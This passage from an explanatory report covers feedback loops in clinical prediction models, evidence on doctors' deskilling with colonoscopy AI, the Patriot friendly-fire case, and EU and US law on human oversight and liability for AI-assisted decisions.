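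Updating a model on recent data usually helps, and it did here as long as the labels were correct. With the feedback loop, a model trained on the oldest records and never updated did better than one updated every year. Refitting only on the past year's data, which earlier researchers had recommended to keep up with change, was among the worst methods.

The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the clinician followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues also tried a clinician whose trust fell as the model's false-positive rate rose. This worked with one type of model but not with another, because they measured that rate on the original training data, where the second model seemed to be improving.

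In the simulation, harm grows far faster than a hospital would tolerate. Of every 1,000 patients, about 900 would otherwise survive, but fully trusting the model would lead to the deaths of 180 of them in the first round. The hospital would notice deaths rising from 100 to 280. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. It makes a good case that errors can reinforce themselves, but it can't show how quickly this would happen on a real ward.

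In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated a better case, in which doctors act on predictions and prevent harm. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results, which are based on 130,000 critical-care admissions.

| What the simulated hospital does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
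| Uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

If a model correctly identified 90 per cent of survivors at first, losing 39 per cent of its specificity would reduce that to about 55 per cent. Specificity probably fell because many patients who looked likely to die now survived, so the warning signs no longer distinguished as well between patients who died and those who survived.

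The middle row is perhaps the most worrying, because the new model had never influenced anyone. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that death may follow sepsis, so a model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also changes who dies. A developer could check a new model for feedback from its own advice and still train it on data that another program had altered.

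More recent work still gives hospitals a reason to retrain their models. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. Because this was a simulation of past years, probably nobody acted on the predictions, in which case they couldn't have corrupted the new data. Retraining can therefore help when the data drifts for outside reasons, but do damage when the model itself caused the change. Many hospitals may not face this problem yet, since *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often lack any strategy for updating.

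### Why a harmful model can look accurate

A single round of use can do harm without any retraining, and the usual checks may miss it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions for this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

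Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours have radiotherapy | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The model appears to perform better even though twenty more patients die. It already ranked slow-growing tumours above fast-growing ones, and its advice has widened the gap in outcomes between the two groups.

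The general result covers a hospital that used to treat everyone, or no one, and now decides whom to treat using a model based on one yes-or-no feature. If the mix of patients stays the same, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, either because the better-off group improved or because the worse-off group declined. When the hospital treats the patients with the better prognosis and the treatment helps both groups, the AUC can't fall. These results hold however accurate the model was on the old records.

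| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treated everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treated no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Half the cells under "If the AUC falls" describe beneficial models, so a hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would lose some that were saving lives.

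Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it has changed nobody's chances. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 50 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours and survival is now 30 per cent, so a calibration check would flag the model, but it would also flag a model that saved lives.

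Real hospitals rarely start from treating everyone or no one, and their models use many features, so few hospitals can read the answer off this table. The researchers recommend using it only to judge a model that a hospital introduced without a proper trial. Still, one counterexample shows that a steady AUC doesn't prove a model is safe. The researchers note that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring concentrates on predictive performance. They would prefer a trial that gives a random selection of clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

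### Stable predictions

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced "performative prediction" as a general name for predictions that influence what they predict. They called a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped create produces the same model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple case that works for a hospital too. Let *u* be the share of a group of patients who would come to harm if the model had no influence, *p* the share that the model predicts, and β the strength of its influence. Then

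recorded harm = *u* + β*p*.

Suppose *u* is 40 per cent and β is −0.6. β is negative because doctors take more precautions when the predicted risk is higher. The hospital retrains the system after each round, so each prediction is the harm recorded in the previous round.

| Round | Predicted harm | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 21.8% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 26.9% |
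| Eventually | 25% | 25% |

The predictions settle at *u* / (1 − β) = 40 / 1.6 = 25 per cent. They settle only if β is between −1 and 1. With a stronger negative influence, the swings would grow until the formula stopped making sense.

At 25 per cent, the model's prediction is stable and matches its records exactly, but it badly understates the danger to a patient who gets no precautions. The hospital had its best results in the first round, when 16 per cent of patients came to harm and the prediction was furthest from the record.

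Predictions can settle at the same figure when the model causes harm. If only 10 per cent of patients would come to harm without the model's influence, but pessimistic predictions lead doctors to withhold care (β = 0.6), the predictions settle at 10 / 0.4 = 25 per cent again. The final records therefore look identical whether the model is preventing harm or causing most of it.

Perdomo and colleagues also defined a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest possible error on the data that results from its use. In their survey *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal and can even have the largest error of any model. An optimal model may still be bad for patients. For example, if doctors let every patient die who was predicted to die, the model's predictions of death would never be wrong.

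Hardt shows that one can in principle work out the model's influence from two retrainings. In the table, the prediction first fell by 24 points and then rose by 14.4, so β = 14.4 / −24 = −0.6. The underlying risk is 16 + 0.6 × 40 = 40 per cent. This works only while the underlying risk and the doctors' response both stay the same, and a hospital most needs to know the underlying risk when one of them may have changed.

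### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy repairs all the records.

| Remedy | What it can repair | Main cost | Ethical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from outcomes | Decisions changed by advice | Following up patients | Little |
| A judgement before the advice | Decisions changed by advice | Doctors' time | Little |
| No advice in a random share of cases | Decisions and outcomes changed by advice | Worse decisions in those cases, if the advice is good | Some patients lose a useful warning |
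| Causal adjustment | Changed and unseen outcomes, if its assumptions hold | Large data sets and skilled analysts | A wrong assumption may conceal harm |
| Logging exposure to advice | Nothing by itself | Changes to record software | Staff may feel watched |

When a patient's outcome is missing or late, a hospital can use another source to label the case. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compared them with an imaging program's predictions. This takes little effort, but the language model can misread a report, and the reports are independent evidence only if the radiologists wrote them without seeing the program's predictions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026)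 uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to cardiac-arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It evaluates the models separately on known and estimated outcomes, so readers can at least tell which results depend on the estimates.

**Judgements before the advice.** If the hospital used the doctor's decisions from before she saw the advice as labels, it would measure a precision of 31 per cent, whether or not she later obeyed every flag. That figure is too low, because she misses many harmful orders. Her first judgement may also become less independent over the years, because a doctor who has seen a thousand flags about steroids probably thinks about steroids differently.

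**A random share without advice.** Suppose the hospital withholds advice from a random 5 per cent of orders. In every 10,000 orders, the doctor would decide 500 without help. She would miss about nine more harmful orders than with advice, and needlessly stop about five fewer safe ones. In return, the hospital would learn more about the orders that the adviser would have flagged, which would be about 100 of the 500. The doctor would stop 31 of these by herself, and 12 of the other 69 would do harm. The hospital would still need specialists to judge the 31, because it can't observe whether an order she stopped would have done harm. If they judged correctly, they would find 28 more harmful orders, and the hospital would get the true precision of 40 per cent.

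Nine missed harms are a lot to accept in order to measure the effect of advice by withholding it. Withholding advice is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, as in the Kenyan trial that assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. It would be much harder to defend for a sepsis alert that had already reduced deaths. The screen should also tell the doctor when the adviser hasn't checked an order.

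Some proposals would leave some patients without the treatment the model recommends. Fybish and Susnjak regard this as ethically problematic, and a doctor who believed a patient was in danger could hardly withhold treatment for the sake of a data set. Adam and colleagues also object to randomising on practical grounds, because clinicians might stop trusting a system that treats similar patients differently.

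**Causal adjustment.** Analysts can sometimes estimate what would have happened without the advice. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a sepsis model that predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors give extra treatment mainly to high-risk patients, so the patients who receive only standard care are mostly low-risk. Comparing the model's predictions with these patients' outcomes therefore tests it mostly on low-risk patients.

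One correction gives more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If doctors treat 90 per cent of high-risk patients, each untreated one counts ten times. In a group of 200 patients flagged as high-risk, the 20 untreated patients would represent the whole group. If eight of the 20 came to harm, the estimate would be 40 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from about 20 to 64 per cent. A more accurate model increases this uncertainty, because doctors then leave even fewer high-risk patients untreated.

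Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk and look for changes over time. They prove that this works if the choice of treatment depends only on the prediction, or if the bias in that choice stays constant. They also show how to allow for other recorded facts. The judge in the invented court breaks the first condition, because she sees relatives who aren't in the data. When a decision-maker has such private information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers in some cases. The data alone show only that between 10 and 410 of the 500 defendants who had missed court before would miss it again.

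Another method compares patients just above and just below the model's cut-off for treatment. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk above 20 per cent, those at 19 and 21 per cent are nearly alike except for the treatment, so any difference in their outcomes is probably due to it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that hospitals update during use, in which earlier patients' outcomes affect later patients' treatment. The method doesn't require doctors to withhold treatment they would otherwise give, which makes it attractive once a trial has become unethical. But it assumes that staff can't adjust the inputs to move a patient across the cut-off, and in its basic form it shows the effect only for patients near the cut-off.

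**Logging exposure.** Vaid and his colleagues recommended that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. If the records show whether the doctor saw a flag, the hospital can leave advised cases out of the training data or weight them differently. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best practical remedy was to drop every new case in which the model had predicted death. If the invented hospital similarly dropped its 200 flagged orders, it would lose 80 of its 100 harmful ones. It would have to keep records from before the adviser arrived, as the simulation did, or its next adviser would have hardly any harmful orders to learn from.

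*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that AI has influenced and pausing retraining when they exceed a threshold. A threshold that is too low will pause retraining unnecessarily, and one that is too high will let mistakes build up. Record software may not expose the information that the tags need, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance of their judgement. According to the paper, no hospital is known to use such a system. Hospitals would still benefit from logging AI's influence now, even before they decide how to use the data, because they can't reconstruct it later.

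## Keeping the person able to decide

A hospital can learn from its doctors' disagreements with an advisory system only while the doctors are still able to disagree. Besides an override button, a doctor needs the skill to judge a case without the system, enough time and information to do it, the authority to refuse the advice, and some assurance that nobody will punish her for a reasonable refusal.

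### Skill after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection programs mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor withdraws the camera. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

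Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The centres introduced a detection program in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the introduction (795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after (648 examinations), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

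A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop. The later group included more men, but that doesn't explain the drop, because men have more adenomas and their larger share should have raised the rate slightly. But Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients were examined without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, and doctors find less when they hurry.

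The doctors may well have been hurried. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program arrived. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

*Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, in The ASCO Post, reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those 734 examinations, down from 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. Their own searching may have worsened by more than the AI could make up for. Alternatively, the workload or some change in the patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

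Detection programs could plausibly cause a real decline by making doctors search less. Troya and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the video when a detection program was running. Doctors who get used to waiting for its marks may search less when it is off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call this skill reallocation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the bowel wall fully. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it will need when the tool is missing or wrong.

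In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating. They also raised a possible problem with the many trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI. If the same doctors perform both, using AI may have made their unaided examinations worse, and the trials would then exaggerate AI's benefit.

Mori also took part in a later Norwegian trial, which found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

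| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as before they used it (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent interval 0.79 to 1.34). They had neither lost skill nor learned much from the program's marks. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

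The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval would allow a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. By a standard calculation, a study needs nearly 1,400 examinations in each phase to detect a change from 30 to 35 per cent reliably. The inexperienced doctors performed only 476 in the last phase, and three of the seven contributed just 56 of those. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

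Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss might be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, casts doubt on this explanation. The hospital in the study installed AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors also worked both with and without AI. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline.

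The Japanese result also has problems. Doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients examined without AI and 16 examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the research group attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is probably right, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres and doctors were unlikely to miss them. But if such differences remained after matching, they could have affected the adenoma results too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, and the Polish result is best treated as a warning that other hospitals should check for deskilling themselves.

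Watching results with the adviser switched on won't reveal a loss of unaided skill. Suppose that over several years the number of harmful orders the invented doctor stops on her own falls from 70 in 100 to 60. If her second look still catches three-quarters of the flagged harmful orders she first let through, she misses 16 with the adviser's help, compared with 12 before. When the adviser breaks down, she misses 40 instead of 30.

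van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the system off. The audit would have to cover a whole department. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 examinations in each period, more than most doctors could supply in a reasonable time. Auto-validation in laboratories raises the same concern, because pathologists get little practice on reports they never see.

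### A minute to decide

A skilled person can still be unable to decide if they lack the facts and the time. In the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the published summary of the British inquiry, explains what the battery's crew knew.

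The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles at about 2.48 a.m. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent it a radio signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and it was so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture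 of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused more on recognising typical threats than on false alarms.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the crew were a gate, since their missile would not have launched without them. They even checked for an identification signal and found none. But the computer had already counted the missing signal as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check added little to what they knew from the symbol. It would have exposed a mistake only if the Tornado's equipment had been working. To have reason to doubt the symbol, the crew needed information from outside the system, such as a call from headquarters saying that British aircraft were on their way home.

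They also needed to know how common false alarms were likely to be. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, a US Defense Science Board task force noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties, it would still have produced about four false alarms. The task force found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

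The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is hard to blame them for not waiting, because a delay could have killed them if the symbol had been right, while firing at a real missile would not have endangered them. Woods expected people in this position to stop overriding their machines. The useful changes come before the last minute: a narrower definition of the threat, working communications, and practice at recognising friendly aircraft that the system has misidentified. Adding a confirmation button in the last minute would not fix the problem.

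A doctor usually has more than a minute to decide, but a hospital can take that time away. If it gives her 200 flags to review in an afternoon and no access to the patients' files, she is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, though the stakes in each case are lower.

### Authority in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

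These duties don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. Wilson and colleagues say that the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear. Awareness is also a weak requirement, since people can't tell from a general warning which recommendations are wrong.

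Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but she can then usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Wilson and colleagues think most AI deployments probably involve a person somewhere and so fall outside the rule, which covers only solely automated decisions.

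The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 closed part of the gap. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The legal status of advice can therefore depend on what people do with it. If a bank's staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score may count as the decision, even if the bank's procedures call for human judgement. A record of how often staff overrode the score would be useful evidence in such a dispute.

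A 2016 US statute exempts some decision-support programs from medical-device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration reasoned that clinicians facing an urgent decision may not have time for such a review. Its current guidance, from January 2026, keeps the review condition but is more lenient toward programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The colonoscopy programs don't qualify for the exemption because it excludes software that analyses medical images.

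The test of whether a doctor could check the advice is sensible in principle, but a program can provide its reasons and sources to a doctor who never has time to open them.

California's 2026 law prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone, so compliance depends on whether a person took part in the decision. A manager who reads the employee's file and hears her account could catch a serious mistake. But simply having a manager sign a list of names would also meet the requirement, without protecting anybody, unless the courts ask what the manager actually did.

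### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rule makes a bad system look acceptable. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid responsibility for the harm.

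An agency might buy a risk score that it could never defend as an automatic decision, then assign an official to approve each result. This makes the objections to the score seem less serious, and lets the agency blame the official when the score is wrong. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law (withdrawn in 2025) that would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have reduced its liability by describing its product as having a human in the loop.

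Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification.

His account of the evidence is somewhat too pessimistic. People do follow a lot of wrong advice, but Allegheny County's call workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. A rule that allowed the county to act on the score alone would have removed that protection. Human review also has a purpose apart from accuracy. Someone who has lost a job or a loan can tell a reviewer about a fact that no database contains, and the reviewer may be able to act on it.

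Abolishing oversight rules would also leave flawed algorithms in place, with fewer people able to stop them. It would be better to keep the rules and add Green's demand for evidence. The rules could require a hospital or agency to publish the results of the planted-error tests that Neely recommends. If its staff catch hardly any of the errors, their approval shouldn't count in the system's favour.

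### Liability and the pressure to agree

Even an official with full legal authority to overrule a system may decide that doing so is too risky. In Science Media Centre España's collection of reactions to the Polish study, Allan Tucker suggests that an expert who imagines having to defend overruling an AI may find it safer to agree.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, that tested how potential jurors see such cases. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that an AI correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before the AI's result arrived and again afterwards, and missed the bleed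 both times.

Nearly 75 per cent of participants who were told that the radiologist did one reading thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent of those told about two readings. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. Penn State describes participants as almost 50 per cent more likely to side against the radiologist who did one reading, but the increase from 53 to nearly 75 per cent is closer to 40 per cent.

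The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the difference in procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that two readings may look like deliberate judgement, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits poorly because the radiologist rejected the AI's warning. Participants may instead have thought that one reading was not enough to justify rejecting it. The study didn't examine their reasons.

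Reading first and then consulting the AI is a form of judging before advice, so a hospital might adopt the practice for legal protection even where the evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. The protection is limited, since more than half the participants still found against the careful radiologist. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. The participants also judged a written case, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. Their answers are still useful because most malpractice claims settle out of court, partly on the basis of what lawyers expect a jury to do.

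The experiment had no version in which the radiologist agreed with the AI, so it can't show by itself that people punish disagreement. The same team had tested that earlier with the same case, and Penn State reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing the bleed if the AI had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the effect. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists are under pressure because if they disagree with AI and are wrong, it will be used against them.

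The numbers from the invented hospital show how this pressure can hurt patients. The doctor overrides 110 flags, of which six are right. If a missed harm is as bad as ten needless stops, she serves her patients best by overriding all 110, because cancelling those orders would prevent six harms, worth 60 needless stops, but would also stop 104 safe orders. But if the prospect of a lawsuit makes her count each missed harm as 20 needless stops, the six harms outweigh the 104 safe orders, 120 to 104, and she cancels everything the adviser flags.

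She is safer from a lawsuit, but 104 more patients go without a drug they needed. Few of them will sue, since a patient whose pain lasts another night may never learn that the prescription was safe. Baird points out that in radiology, the harm from agreeing with an adviser falls on patients, who face unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety. The hospital also loses the overrides that could have helped it correct the adviser.

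A hospital has little control over juries, but in its own reviews it can judge an override by what the doctor knew at the time and investigate needless stops as seriously as missed harms. Reviewers would then also question decisions to agree with the adviser, which otherwise go unquestioned. The mock jurors' reactions suggest that lawyers could use the adviser's error rate to defend a doctor, but they can do so only if the hospital has measured it.
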